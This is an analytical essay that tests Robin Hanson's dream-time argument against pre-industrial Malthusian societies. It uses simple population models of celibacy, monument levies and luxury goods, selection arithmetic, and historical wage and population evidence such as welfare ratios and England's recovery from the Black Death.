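# Costly Values in Pre-Industrial Malthusian Societies: A Test of the Dream-Time Argument

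## The dream-time argument and what it predicts about the past

The American economist Robin Hanson sets out the dream-time argument in a short essay, *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He holds that people in rich countries can act on beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival or their number of descendants, because wealth protects them from the consequences. He expects this protection to be temporary. Once population has caught up with output, and incomes have fallen to a level where people can only just replace themselves, he expects competition to again favour those whose behaviour helps them multiply. The name comes from Aboriginal Australian tradition, where the dreamtime is the age that set the values and laws of society. Hanson thinks our distant descendants will see our era as a similar time of legend, when delusions shaped history.

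The argument is about the far future, but most of its conditions have held before. Until about 1800, nearly everyone lived much closer to that replacement level than people in rich countries do now, in scattered societies that changed slowly. Yet they supported monks and nuns, built pyramids and cathedrals, spent heavily on ritual and kept many holy days. Perhaps these practices had hard-to-see benefits that offset the resources they used. Perhaps competition had not had time to eliminate them before industry arrived, or perhaps it is a weaker force than Hanson supposes.

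### The premises

Hanson starts from the fact that income per head has been rising only because total income has grown faster than population. He argues that this difference in growth rates must eventually disappear. If total income doubled just once a century, far more slowly than it does now, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, with only some 10^70 atoms in the galaxy to produce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a version in which Hanson assumes a doubling time of roughly fifteen years, close to the recent rate, and reaches a factor of 10^200 within ten thousand years. Spreading into space would not delay the limit for long. The computer scientist Nick Szabo explains in *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) that emigration beyond the solar system adds resources only polynomially, as some fixed power of the time elapsed, while population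 and output grow exponentially.

The economist Bryan Caplan was baffled by this. He argued at Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, so people who accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones could keep getting richer inside simulations, regardless of the supply of atoms. That may well be right about entertainment, but it applies less to food and other things a population needs in proportion to its numbers, and in *Good News About Subsistence* Caplan accepts Hanson's conclusion for flesh-and-blood lives. The dispute hardly matters for the historical question, because pre-industrial output grew so slowly that population easily kept up.

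Slow economic growth alone would not make people poor. They could stay rich by having few children, as they have since the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as incomes rose. Hanson argues that although birth rates fell on average, some subgroups never went through this transition, citing Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons. If such groups keep their high birth rates, they will make up a growing share of the population, until the whole population grows faster than the economy and income per head falls.

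This step requires two conditions. First, people must be free to choose how many children they have, and Hanson exempts a world in which "strong central controls" prevent this. Second, the inclination to have large families must pass from parents to children. Hanson leaves the second condition implicit in the 2009 essay, but in a passage that Caplan quotes in *Good News About Subsistence*, Hanson says he expects a substantial fraction of people to have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least every century. If the children of large religious families leave the faith and have two children each, the step fails or at least happens much more slowly.

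The remaining step in the argument, from income to behaviour, is the one that history can test. *This is the Dream Time* lists reasons why the present is so rich in delusions, by which Hanson means wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that have real consequences. One is that wealth buffers people against their own mistakes. He also thinks people evolved to spend more on leisure, charity, medicine and morals in good times, when allies and reputation were the only investments likely to last until bad times. A permanently rich era therefore triggers such spending permanently. But several of his reasons concern speed and novelty. Knowledge changes so fast that nothing seems impossible. Habits of self-presentation that served people well in small bands misfire in a changed world, and specialists produce stories, art and drugs far more potent than anything those bands had.

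Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, distinguishes the effects of wealth from those of rapid technological change. Wealth well above subsistence lets people pursue what they value directly. Rapid technological change stops selection from running to completion, because a practice that suits one level of technology has no time to spread before the next level arrives. Pre-industrial farmers had little wealth and their technology changed slowly, so they are a useful test. If their costly practices lasted, neither wealth nor rapid technological change can explain much of that persistence.

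### Foragers, and the missing farmers

Oddly, the essay does not mention farmers. Hanson compares our hunting ancestors, ourselves and our distant descendants. The hunters lived near subsistence in a fragmented world, with slow growth and rare contact between strange cultures. They had plenty of false ideas, but these seldom did them much harm, and their behaviour was "usually adaptive". Hanson expects our distant descendants to resemble them in this. His claim that the present is the most deluded and unadaptive era there has ever been covers the farming era only by implication. His summary in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) keeps the three-way comparison, with ancestors and descendants both living nearer to subsistence and behaving more adaptively than we do.

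Hanson filled the gap about a year after the essay, in *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010). He thinks genes and culture had some time to adapt in the ten thousand years since farming began, but so little that "we should expect much less than full adaptation", with some forager ways surviving as vestiges. He also lists religion, honour and politeness among the innovations that led farmers to do quite unnatural things. A companion post, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Past*, proposes a mechanism. Powerful gods who punished norm-breakers gave farmers a reason to control themselves, and the threat worked best on poor people who lived close to death. On this account, farmers worked longer hours than foragers and had less time for music, dance and story-telling. Hanson thinks forager habits return as people grow rich, a theme he still pursues in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026).

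These additions change what the argument predicts about the farming era. Costly ritual might now be useful, in which case competition could spread it instead of removing it. Leisure that survives among hard-pressed farmers becomes a vestige that has not yet disappeared. Each idea is reasonable, but together they make the argument a little too flexible, because any practice that lasted can be called either useful or on its way out. The prediction needs to be more specific to be testable.

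### Subsistence in a Malthusian society

In a Malthusian society, population growth absorbs gains in output, so typical incomes return to a long-run level. The idea goes back to the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834). In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark derives it from three assumptions: the birth rate rises with material living standards, the death rate falls with them, and living standards fall as population grows, because more people have to work the same land.

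Suppose somebody introduces a better plough. Output per head rises, so fewer people die and more are born. As more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and income per head falls until births equal deaths again. The lasting effect of the plough is a larger population living about as well as before. The same process runs in reverse when an epidemic reduces the population. The survivors have more land each, so incomes rise and births exceed deaths until the land fills up again.

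Economists call that resting point subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. It is usually well above the bare physical minimum, the income a person needs to stay alive. In Clark's figures for England, a labourer could stay alive and fit for work on two pounds of wheat a day, about 2,400 calories. The poorest labourers earned the equivalent of nine pounds a day in 1650 and eighteen in 1400. The population was stable in both periods, so both wages were at subsistence by definition. Those wages also had to cover children, clothing, fuel and shelter, but output still exceeded what the population needed for the bare physical minimum. That margin is the surplus, and any costly practice has to draw on it.

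The same country could have different subsistence wages because the level depends only on how births and deaths respond to income, not on technology. Disease and war raise the subsistence wage by increasing deaths at any given income, and customs that limit births raise it too. Other things equal, a society where many adults remain celibate should therefore have a somewhat higher income per person than one where everybody marries young.

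People who are "near subsistence" in this sense can still have income to spare. In *Good News About Subsistence*, Caplan argues against Hanson's gloomier readers that where the average person can support only two children, anyone willing to forgo a child can still buy a lot of fun. The pressure on a costly value comes from neighbours who spend the same income on a third child, and it exists even when nobody is hungry. Clark estimates in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* that women before 1800 had on average 2.005 children who survived to adulthood, although a woman can bear twelve or more. His figures for six European populations between 1300 and 1800 range from 1.93 in Iceland to 2.095 in Norway. The pressure could therefore be severe, since a line of families that reliably raised three children would grow by half in every generation while the rest of the population stayed about the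 same size.

### Costly values and non-adaptive values

A costly value is one whose pursuit uses up goods, time or chances to have children, regardless of any benefits it brings. A costly value is non-adaptive if, even with all its benefits counted, its holders spread more slowly than they would with an available alternative. The dream-time argument concerns only non-adaptive values. It is hard to test mainly because historical records show costs far more readily than benefits.

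A monk has no children, but his vow can still increase the number of children in his family. Three brothers who split the family farm might raise two children each, or six in all. If one of them instead enters a monastery and leaves his share of the land to the other two, those two might raise only five children between them, and the family would have lost by his vow. If they raise nine, the family has gained, and a family custom of giving one son to the church will spread faster than a custom of dividing the land among all the sons.

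Evolutionary biologists would apply a stricter test to the monk, inclusive fitness, which adds to a person's own reproduction his effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece or nephew carries on average a quarter of an uncle's. The monk gave up two children, so he breaks even only if his brothers raise four more than they otherwise would have. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they break even at two. With three extra children in the family, the vow therefore serves the parents' genetic interest but harms the son's. A custom that families hand down will spread or shrink with the family's total number of children, while an inborn leaning towards celibacy has to pass the inclusive-fitness test.

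The comparison also depends on the third son's alternatives. If he would have inherited nothing and never married, his vow did not leave the family with fewer grandchildren, however great a sacrifice he felt it to be. If he could have raised six children on empty land a week's walk away, entering the monastery looks like a much worse choice by this measure, even if his brothers benefited from his absence. Hanson applies the same kind of reasoning to larger units in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He argues that where whole communities or teams reproduce together, selection favours habits that help both the unit and its parts to reproduce. He does not discuss kin there, but his reasoning could extend to them.

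### Three strengths of the prediction

People use the dream-time argument to make different claims, the strongest of which is that non-adaptive values vanish. Nick Bostrom had already explored futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about (*The Future of Human Evolution*, 2004). To refute the strongest claim about the past, it would be enough to find one society near subsistence where a non-adaptive value persisted for so many generations that selection should have eliminated it. The evidence would have to show that people who held the value left fewer descendants than neighbours who did not, even when their relatives' descendants are counted.

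A more moderate version lets non-adaptive values survive as long as they take only a small share of resources. This version best fits Hanson's claim that foragers' illusions rarely made them much worse off. Odd customs could last for millennia without contradicting it. A counterexample would be a society near subsistence that for centuries put a large part of its grain, labour or young adults into something that brought no return. *This is the Dream Time* gives no threshold for what counts as large. Share of the surplus is probably a better measure than share of total output, because the surplus is all that a society could divert without people dying. A cult that takes 5% of the harvest uses 10% of the surplus if the surplus is 50% of the harvest, but half of the surplus if it is only 10%.

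The mildest version of the argument claims only that non-adaptive values tend to decline. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson writes that people who do not care about winning the evolutionary game must accept that tendencies like theirs will be a "declining fraction of future behavior". The persistence of costly practices, even on a grand scale, is weak evidence against this version because the practices may still be declining, so a test has to show whether they are shrinking or growing. If costly practices across many societies were no more likely to shrink than to grow, or if they grew while the land filled up and incomes fell, that would be evidence against even the mildest version.

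In *Good News About Subsistence*, Caplan takes comfort that families with fewer children will be outnumbered but will not die out, provided they do not fall below replacement. Such families can meet this condition in a growing population, but in a Malthusian society that has reached its ceiling, the average family only just replaces itself, so any family that reliably raises fewer children than average is below replacement. If a value passes only from parents to children, a steady tendency to decline therefore ends in disappearance. The mild and strong versions of the argument differ over how long this takes and whether anything adds new holders of the value in the meantime.

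### Four ways a costly practice could last

A practice that looks wasteful can still bring benefits. A funeral feast might secure allies for the heirs, and a shared cult might let strangers trade with less fear of fraud. Hanson himself uses such hidden benefits to explain farmers' gods and the self-flattering beliefs with which people signal loyalty and ability to each other. If this is why costly practices lasted, the dream-time argument still holds, but the future it describes is less bleak, since competition would evidently leave room for cathedrals. Assadi remarks that many features of the world religions have endured without seeming to be the most competitively advantageous. A defender of the argument can always reply that they must have been advantageous or they would not have endured, but that reply is circular without independent evidence of the benefit, such as extra nieces and nephews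 in a genealogy.

Costly practices may also survive where somebody holds a surplus that competitors cannot reach. Typical incomes were near subsistence, but kings, landlords and abbots lived far above it. As long as they could defend their rents, they could spend them as they liked. Hanson seems to grant this in passing when his sketch of farming societies, reprinted in *Our Past*, describes hereditary elites as behaving more like foragers than the people below them do. Assadi describes a more general condition in which defence has a strong advantage over attack, so local authorities can ignore competitive pressure altogether. If protected surpluses sustained costly practices, those practices should cluster where the rents were and end abruptly when a conqueror or a reforming king seized the endowments.

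Selection may also have been too weak or too slow to remove costly values. A value that reduces its holders' descendants by one percent can persist for centuries, and changes in crops, climate and rule during the farming era kept altering which values were advantageous. Hanson's remark about ten thousand years points towards this explanation. If so, he is right about the direction of selection and wrong only about how long it takes, which matters little for a forecast that covers a million years.

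The last possibility is that costly values are constantly renewed. A value that passes only from parent to child depends on its holders' fertility, but monasteries recruited each generation from families whose other children married. New cults and new fashions in tomb-building can likewise appear faster than competition eliminates the old ones. In *Staving off cosmic Malthus*, Szabo suggests more generally that culture might keep evolving faster than genes and so keep overcoming genetic adaptation, though he immediately adds that units of culture also compete.

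Hanson's answer, in *On Evolved Values*, uses the example of the colour purple. Making purple more common achieves nothing lasting if purple does not help to reproduce the rest of the package that promotes it, because purple will dwindle once those other elements do. This answer works well against a practice that depletes the families that supply its recruits. It works less well against a practice that takes one child from each of many families and leaves them able to replace themselves, because the supply of recruits never runs out. Such renewal would do the most damage to the dream-time argument, because selection could act against the costly value in every generation, as Hanson describes, without eliminating it.

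## What Malthusian models imply for costly practices

We can partly work out by arithmetic whether selection was too slow to remove costly values or renewal was too fast. A model with one line for births and one for deaths is enough to estimate how much a Malthusian society loses to a costly practice, who bears the loss, and how quickly families that avoid the practice would outgrow the rest.

### Celibacy in the basic model

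Let y be income per person, starting at 1. Suppose each year there are 20 + 15y births and 45 − 10y deaths per 1,000 people, so both are 35 when y = 1. Suppose also that income per person is proportional to population to the power −0.5, so quadrupling the population on the same land would halve it. These numbers are illustrative. If real populations responded more weakly to income, they would take longer to adjust.

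If a share c of adults remain celibate, births become (1 − c)(20 + 15y). When c is 0.1, births fall short of deaths at the old income, and the population shrinks until the two rates are equal again at about 33.5 per 1,000, with y at about 1.15. Income reaches that level only when the population is about 24% smaller. People are then richer than before and live about a year longer on average.

This assumes that celibates do ordinary work. If they pray all day and eat as much as everyone else, the farmers have to feed them. Consumption per person still settles at 1.15, so the average person is still better off, but the population ends up 32% smaller.

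### A levy for monuments

Building monuments does not change birth or death rates at any given income. Suppose each peasant produces and keeps 1, and a king starts taking 10% of the harvest. Peasants at first keep only 0.9 each, so deaths exceed births by 2.5 per 1,000 a year. The population declines until each peasant produces 1.11 and keeps 1 after the levy, when births again equal deaths. By then there are 19% fewer peasants, which is the whole effect if the king burns the grain on an altar. If he instead feeds builders at the same income of 1, the grain supports a workforce equal to 9% of the original population, so the total population falls by only 10%.

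| Society | Income per person | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Farming population | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No costly practice | 1.00 | 35.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of adults celibate, all working | 1.15 | 33.5 | 76 | 76 |
| 10% levy, grain destroyed | 1.00 | 35.0 | 81 | 81 |
| 10% levy, grain feeds builders | 1.00 | 35.0 | 81 | 90 |

In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark considers a similar case, a poll tax of 10% of average income that a ruler wastes on palaces, temples and armies. He concludes that such taxes had no long-run effect on welfare or life expectancy. That follows from the model, but the adjustment is slow. With the numbers above, peasants need about sixty years to recover half of the income they lost, and in the meantime more of them die and fewer are born. Once the adjustment is over, the only remaining loss is a smaller population. A peasant born three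 centuries after the levy began is about as well fed as one in a kingdom that never imposed it. Stable wages are therefore not evidence that a society spent little on monuments.

The number of people the monuments displace depends on how much food those people would have grown. *The Third Check* (Allen 2025) models a village in northern Mesopotamia, using engineering estimates of what each farming technique could produce. If the villagers hold their land in common and use ploughs, the village grows to 216 families, who eat the entire harvest. A landlord maximizing rent would keep only 141 farms. The rent would feed another 59 families of soldiers, builders, potters and priests, so the land would support 200 families instead of 216.

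Nearly 30% of these people do no farming, yet the village is only 7% smaller. In the simpler model, keeping that share of people off the land would shrink the population by 30%. The difference arises because Allen's village runs out of unused farmland at 141 farms. Beyond that point, extra workers add less than a quarter as much food as earlier ones did. A crowded country can therefore build on a large scale with a modest loss of population, and the loss could be smaller still if the builders are farmers with nothing to do between harvests.

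The surplus remains available for monuments only if its owners do not use it to raise more children. Allen thinks they mostly did not. Temples, monasteries and colleges owned much of the land and restricted who could live off it, sometimes to celibates. Private families used entails, which prevented heirs from dividing an estate. These restrictions help explain how the surplus could stay protected for centuries from the owners' descendants as well as from rivals.

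### Families that avoid the cost

No peasant family can outbreed its neighbours by escaping the king's levy, because none can escape it. But if families can refuse to send anyone to a monastery, those that refuse can outbreed the rest. In the society where a tenth of adults are celibate, a family with no celibates still gets the higher income that other people's celibacy brings. It has about 37 births per 1,000 and the same 33.5 deaths as everyone else, so it doubles in a little under two centuries while the population as a whole stays level.

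Suppose that people with a trait leave a fraction s fewer descendants per generation than other people, and that children always take after their parents. Under a simple rule from population genetics, the odds of the trait, meaning the ratio of people who have it to people who don't, are multiplied by (1 − s) each generation, and so by (1 − s)^t after t generations. Lecture notes from ICTS, an Indian research centre, derive the same rule for an advantageous gene, whose odds are multiplied by (1 + s) each generation.

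Small differences in s lead to very different results over historical time. With s = 0.01, about 30% of a trait's initial odds remain after 120 generations, or about 3,000 years at 25 years per generation. If half the population held the trait at the start, 23% would still hold it at the end. With s = 0.05, only about 0.2% of the initial odds remain. The celibacy example implies an s of about 0.09, enough to halve the odds every seven or eight generations.

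These calculations leave out luck, as does the basic model in LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection*. In a village of a few dozen families, luck could easily outweigh a 1% disadvantage, but it matters much less across a whole kingdom. A widespread value that lasted three thousand years by passing only from parent to child must therefore have reduced its holders' descendants very little, perhaps by a percent or two per generation. If the reduction was larger, people must have kept acquiring the value in some other way.

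### Renewal against removal

Suppose that in each generation a fraction μ of the people who lack a value adopt it, perhaps because of a preacher or a fashion. If p is the share of people who hold the value, selection lowers p by about s × p(1 − p) each generation, and conversion raises it by about μ(1 − p). The two changes cancel when p = μ/s. Geneticists call a version of this result mutation–selection balance, with new mutations in place of converts.

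The balance can preserve a value that greatly reduces its holders' descendants. If a value reduces them by 10% per generation and half a percent of other people adopt it each generation, it settles at about 5% of the population. In a celibate order, s is 1 because no holder has children, so the order's share of the population equals the share of each new generation that it recruits. The formula applies when μ is well below s. As μ approaches s, the value spreads to nearly everyone.

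Hanson's reply about the colour purple amounts to doubting that μ would stay constant. If some families are more willing than others to give up a child, and pass that willingness on to their children, those families will shrink as a share of the population and recruitment will fall too. In the example above, the custom of giving up a tenth of one's children is itself the trait with an s of 0.09. Renewal can last only if most recruits resemble the landless son who would never have married anyway, or if recruiters can win over people of every background.

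### Bread and flowers

The models so far treat income as a single quantity and assume that everything people consume helps them survive and have children. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) keeps the food limit on population but adds a good that people enjoy and that does not contribute to population growth. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, calls the two goods bread and circuses. Living standards can rise in this model despite the Malthusian limit, because people can consume more circuses without the population growing as a result.

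*If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015), by a co-author of *Entertaining Malthus*, develops a similar model with bread and flowers. Wu calls one good more luxurious than another if, at the margin, it adds more to a person's satisfaction relative to what it adds to population growth. Beef, for example, is a luxury compared with potatoes but a necessity compared with diamonds.

Suppose every household spends a share β of its resources on flowers. Let A be productivity in growing bread and B productivity in growing flowers. Population adjusts until each person has x, just enough bread for the population to replace itself. Each person then has x × (B/A) × β/(1 − β) flowers. If B doubles, everyone permanently has twice as many flowers, and the population does not change. If A doubles instead, the population grows until bread per person is back at x, and each person has half as many flowers. Wu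 uses this to explain why early farmers seem to have lived worse than foragers, since farming increased bread production and therefore population.

A stronger taste for luxury has much the same effect as the king's levy. If income again varies as population to the power −0.5, a society that devotes a tenth of its land and labour to flowers ends up 19% smaller than one that grows none, but with the same amount of bread per head. Wu calls luxury "socially free" for this reason, and adds that the burden falls on people who would otherwise have been born or would not have died.

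The result depends on treating all households as identical. Suppose one family in the flower-growing society has no interest in flowers and eats the extra bread instead. Its bread income is 1.11, so on the birth and death lines used above it would grow by about 2.8 per 1,000 a year, doubling in about 250 years, while its neighbours' numbers stay constant. Flowers therefore slow the growth of the families that want them relative to those that don't, even though they leave the society's long-run bread income per person unchanged. If children inherit their parents' tastes and flowers bring no other advantage, the taste for them should fade within a few thousand years.

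Wu answers that luxuries help their owners attract mates. Collins (2015), in *Sexual Selection Conspicuous Consumption and Economic Growth*, makes a related case with prehistoric handaxes, many of which are far more symmetrical than their users needed for survival. On one theory, a symmetrical axe advertised its maker's quality. If luxury works like this, a family that gives up flowers has more bread but fewer marriages, and selection among families may favour waste. The society still ends up with fewer people, because suitors who gain mates this way do so at other suitors' expense. This explanation fits jewellery and feasts much better than celibacy, or a temple that no individual can take credit for.

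The fixed share β is also doubtful for people this poor. In *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021), households buy manufactured goods only once their income passes a threshold. Below it they spend extra income on children, so better manufacturing does nothing for them until it has improved enough to end the Malthusian state. In Allen's simulations, farmers likewise buy manufactures only with income above 2,600 calories a day, so craftsmen disappear from a village with common land as the land fills up. If the threshold models are closer to the truth, landlords, temples and kings should account for nearly all costly consumption in a full country, and a peasant who spends heavily on ritual while his children go short contradicts these models.

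### Wu on selection between groups

Two-good models imply that if luxury technology had improved even slightly faster than subsistence technology, living standards would have risen steadily for thousands of years. Wu calculates that world population grew about a thousandfold between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which would have required roughly a thirtyfold improvement in subsistence technology. For living standards to stay flat, luxury technology must have improved by the same factor. Wu finds this coincidence hard to believe because crafts allow more division of labour than farming, and a craftsman can keep a profitable secret more easily than a farmer can hide a new crop.

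*Entertaining Malthus* avoids the puzzle by questioning the flat trend. Its abstract cites revised data in which historical living standards varied much more than economists used to think. Wu accepts the flat trend and proposes that selection between groups, mainly through migration and sometimes through conquest, held luxury back.

If a village surrounded by others just like it finds a better way to grow flowers, outsiders move in until life there is no better than elsewhere. The residents then have more flowers than their neighbours but less bread, so deaths exceed births and the village needs a constant stream of newcomers to maintain its population. The newcomers bring inferior flower-growing methods from their home villages, and these gradually replace the better ones. Migration spreads better ways of making bread, however, because a village that improves its bread becomes crowded and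 its emigrants carry the improvement with them.

Wu shows that quite weak selection of this kind could be enough to keep living standards from rising. In a model of two regions, the result depends on how much faster luxury technology tends to grow, how much growth varies between regions, and how strongly population responds to bread. With Wu's illustrative values, luxury technology could inherently grow about two and a half times as fast as subsistence technology without any upward trend in living standards. Similarly, in a simulation of a hundred regions, average living standards rise about tenfold in ten thousand years without migration but stay roughly flat with it, even if only one person in a thousand moves each year when the neighbouring region is twice as rich. Rare migration has such a large effect because isolated regions become more different from each other, so each migrant who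 arrives changes more.

### How far Wu's result extends to costly values

In the simulation where living standards stay flat, newcomers replace local technology with their own even when theirs is worse. Wu concedes that this describes barbarian invasions better than peaceful migration, and also tests a version in which people copy only better methods. In that version, living standards level off only after about 20,000 years, roughly twice the length of the farming era. Without conquest, Wu's model would therefore predict rising luxury throughout recorded history.

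Historical evidence for the migration pattern is good, although it fits other explanations too. Wu reports that in northern European cities between 1600 and 1650, deaths exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year, yet the cities grew by 0.32% a year because people moved in. The cities would have been just as deadly if the migrants had come only for wages, because crowding spreads disease. The migrants evidently did not weaken the urban crafts, since luxuries became cheaper relative to staple food in north-west Europe between 1500 and 1800. Wu's explanation is that by then printing had begun to spread knowledge without migrants.

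The larger gap for the dream-time argument is that these models include no selection among values. Wu holds the taste for luxury, β, constant and lets only technology change, assuming that the result extends easily to culture. It may extend to tastes that everyone shares, but Wu distinguishes universal luxuries, which all people want, from provincial ones, which appeal only within one culture. Nobody moves to another country for its temples unless he already worships its gods. Migration therefore does not affect provincial luxuries, and Wu expects them to grow freely. Most monuments, rituals and religious vows are probably provincial, so on Wu's account they should have survived even as comfort stayed scarce.

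Wu also calls the theory a tautology, because it defines luxury as whatever benefits individuals at the expense of their group's fitness, so competition between groups must work against luxury by definition. A historian would need separate evidence of how a particular temple or fast affected population to know whether it was a luxury in this sense. Wu has such evidence for English food. In the three centuries before 1800, cheaper barley and oats, the staples of the poor, raised population growth, while cheaper wheat or pasture goods made little difference.

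Conquest could still remove provincial luxuries, since an invader can take the land around a temple without valuing the temple. How likely this is depends on how much land a smaller population can hold. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2022) models two groups of hunter-gatherers in which the larger group occupies more land. If a group half the size of its rival can keep more than half as much land, its members have more land each, their income rises, and the group stops shrinking. Both groups then survive indefinitely. If land is exactly proportional to numbers, members of the smaller group have no extra land each, and the group that can raise children with fewer resources or wants them more drives the other out. A society that is 24% smaller because of its monasteries might therefore survive behind mountains or good walls but be driven out on an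 open plain.

A larger population may also not make a society stronger in war. Allen's village supports 216 families under common ownership, but all of them are needed in the fields. Under a landlord it has 200 families, 59 of whom do not farm and could fight. Selection between groups might therefore favour levies even though they reduce the population. A king who spends his levies on pyramids could probably overrun a larger but untaxed neighbour by arming his builders. He would be in more danger from a king with the same revenue who had already been spending it on soldiers.

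## How close to subsistence pre-industrial people lived

The models above assume that extra income raised the population within a few generations. If the response was much weaker, costly practices may have lasted simply because pre-industrial families never faced the pressure Hanson expects our distant descendants to face. It also matters who held the surplus, because poor peasants who paid for a temple out of their own harvest would be a much better counterexample to the dream-time argument than a well-fed king who built one with the peasants' taxes.

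### Technology, crowding and income

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested whether better technology made countries more densely populated without making them richer. There are no direct measurements of technology from the year 1, so they used the number of years since most of a country's inhabitants took up farming. Places that farmed early were still ahead in writing, transport and metalwork thousands of years later. They also scored each country's land by how much was arable and how well its soil and climate suited crops. They compared countries on the same continent in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, adjusting for latitude and for access to coasts and rivers.

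Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer history of farming went with a population density about 1.1% higher. Some hidden advantage might have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor made a second estimate using only the differences in farming dates that they could trace to how many wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication each region had. In the 96 countries with the necessary data, this raised the estimated effect from 1.4% to 2.1%.

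Income per head hardly varied with the length of a country's farming history or the quality of its land. In the 31 countries with income figures for 1500, a 1% longer farming history went with 1.3% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per head. Land that was 1% better went with 0.58% higher population density and 0.04% higher income per head. The results for the years 1 and 1000 look similar, and none of the effects on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

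That evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from so few countries. The margin of error around the 0.16% runs from roughly −0.1% to 0.4%. At the upper end, a country that had farmed for twice as long would have been about a third richer. So technology clearly raised population much more than income, but these data don't rule out a modest lasting gain in living standards.

The income figures are a bigger worry. They come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the sample for 1500 includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, where nobody then kept written accounts. If Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that everyone in the past was about equally poor, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor cite a statement by Maddison suggesting that he didn't. They also reran the analysis with less weight on countries that share an identical income figure, since those figures look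 most like guesses, and the effects on income stayed small. This eases the concern about the repeated figures but doesn't show that the others are accurate.

Even with perfect data, we could not use this kind of comparison to measure how poor people were. The same pattern would appear if everybody lived at three times the bare physical minimum, as long as better technology did not raise incomes further. In Ashraf and Galor's model, parents who spend half as large a share of their income on children end up twice as rich, in a smaller population. We need wages and prices to find out how much people could afford.

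### What a labourer could buy

Robert Allen devised the usual measure, the welfare ratio. He prices a fixed basket of goods in each city and year, then divides a labourer's annual earnings by the basket's cost for a family. At a ratio of 1, one man's full-time wage just supports a family at that standard. Suppose a labourer earns 250 shillings a year and the basket costs 80 shillings for one man. Allen counts a family of four as three adult men, so the family needs 240 shillings and the welfare ratio is 1.04.

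Allen uses two baskets. The bare-bones basket consists mostly of the cheapest local grain, with a little cloth and fuel, and is close to the physical minimum. The respectability basket has a better and more varied diet. Using the respectability basket, Allen finds that labourers in London and Amsterdam had welfare ratios only slightly above 1. Labourers in Florence and Vienna matched them in the fifteenth century, but by the eighteenth their ratios had fallen below 0.5. Labourers in Delhi and Beijing had similarly low ratios.

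Later work on China supports this ranking. In *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, Allen, Bassino and colleagues collected wages and prices for Beijing, Canton and the Suzhou–Shanghai area. They found that eighteenth-century building workers in Asia had about the same real wages as those in the backward parts of Europe, and far lower real wages than those in north-western Europe.

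Roman labourers seem to have belonged to the poorer group. In 301 the emperor Diocletian issued an edict that set maximum wages and prices across the empire, and Allen used it to work out what an unskilled worker could buy. Scheidel (2008) reports that this was about as much as in Florence, Vienna, Beijing or Delhi during parts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and far less than in early modern London or Amsterdam. Actual wages and prices may have differed from those in the edict, but the result is plausible for a pre-industrial economy.

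A labourer's family with a ratio below 0.5 could survive by eating cheaper grain and by having the wife and children earn too. But such a family in eighteenth-century Florence had little left over for candles, feasts or pilgrimages. The ratios are based on the wages of building workers in towns, while most people farmed. Peasants may have lived better than the ratios suggest if they had secure land, or worse if they owed heavy dues.

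A welfare ratio measures how much people could spare, but not how close they were to subsistence. Londoners with a ratio of 1 and Florentines with a ratio below 0.5 could both have been at subsistence if London was the deadlier city. To learn how strong Malthusian pressure was, we need to know how population responded when incomes rose.

### Plague and the slow return

The best evidence comes from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 for reasons unrelated to English wages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, track real wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450. Real daily wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, though annual incomes may have risen by only about 70% because people worked fewer days. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both had returned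 almost exactly to their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues infer from this return that English productivity did not grow before about 1600.

Bouscasse and colleagues treat medieval labour markets as competitive. In *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, the economist James Robinson (2023) asks whether this is anachronistic. The Statute of Labourers, for example, capped wages in 1351 at their level before the plague. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that competition is a simplification. They chose builders because their work was relatively voluntary, and they compare 1340 with 1360 to skip the years when the cap had most effect. They also point out that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates would not change. This defends their productivity series well, but it helps less in judging how much a serf had to spend, because a lord who could raise his dues might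 have taken much of the gain.

After a fall in population, higher incomes brought it back only slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. They estimate that the half-life of a shock, the time population and wages took to get halfway back to their long-run levels, was 354 years if the number of days people worked stayed constant and 116 years if it varied as recent estimates suggest. The 354-year figure is very uncertain because, under that assumption, income may have had no effect on population growth. Earlier studies of England found half-lives of 107 years (Lee and Anderson) and 431 years (Crafts and Mills).

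In *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (2023), the economist Arnaud Deseau reaches a similar figure using a different method. In his model, people with higher incomes are more likely to marry, have more children once married, and are more likely to survive. With values taken from research on England, a 10% rise in income makes the next generation about 3% larger. More people on the same land then earn less each, so the gain shrinks by roughly 15% every 25-year generation. Deseau calculates that the gain has a half-life of 112 years, or between 64 and 230 years using lower or higher published estimates of these responses.

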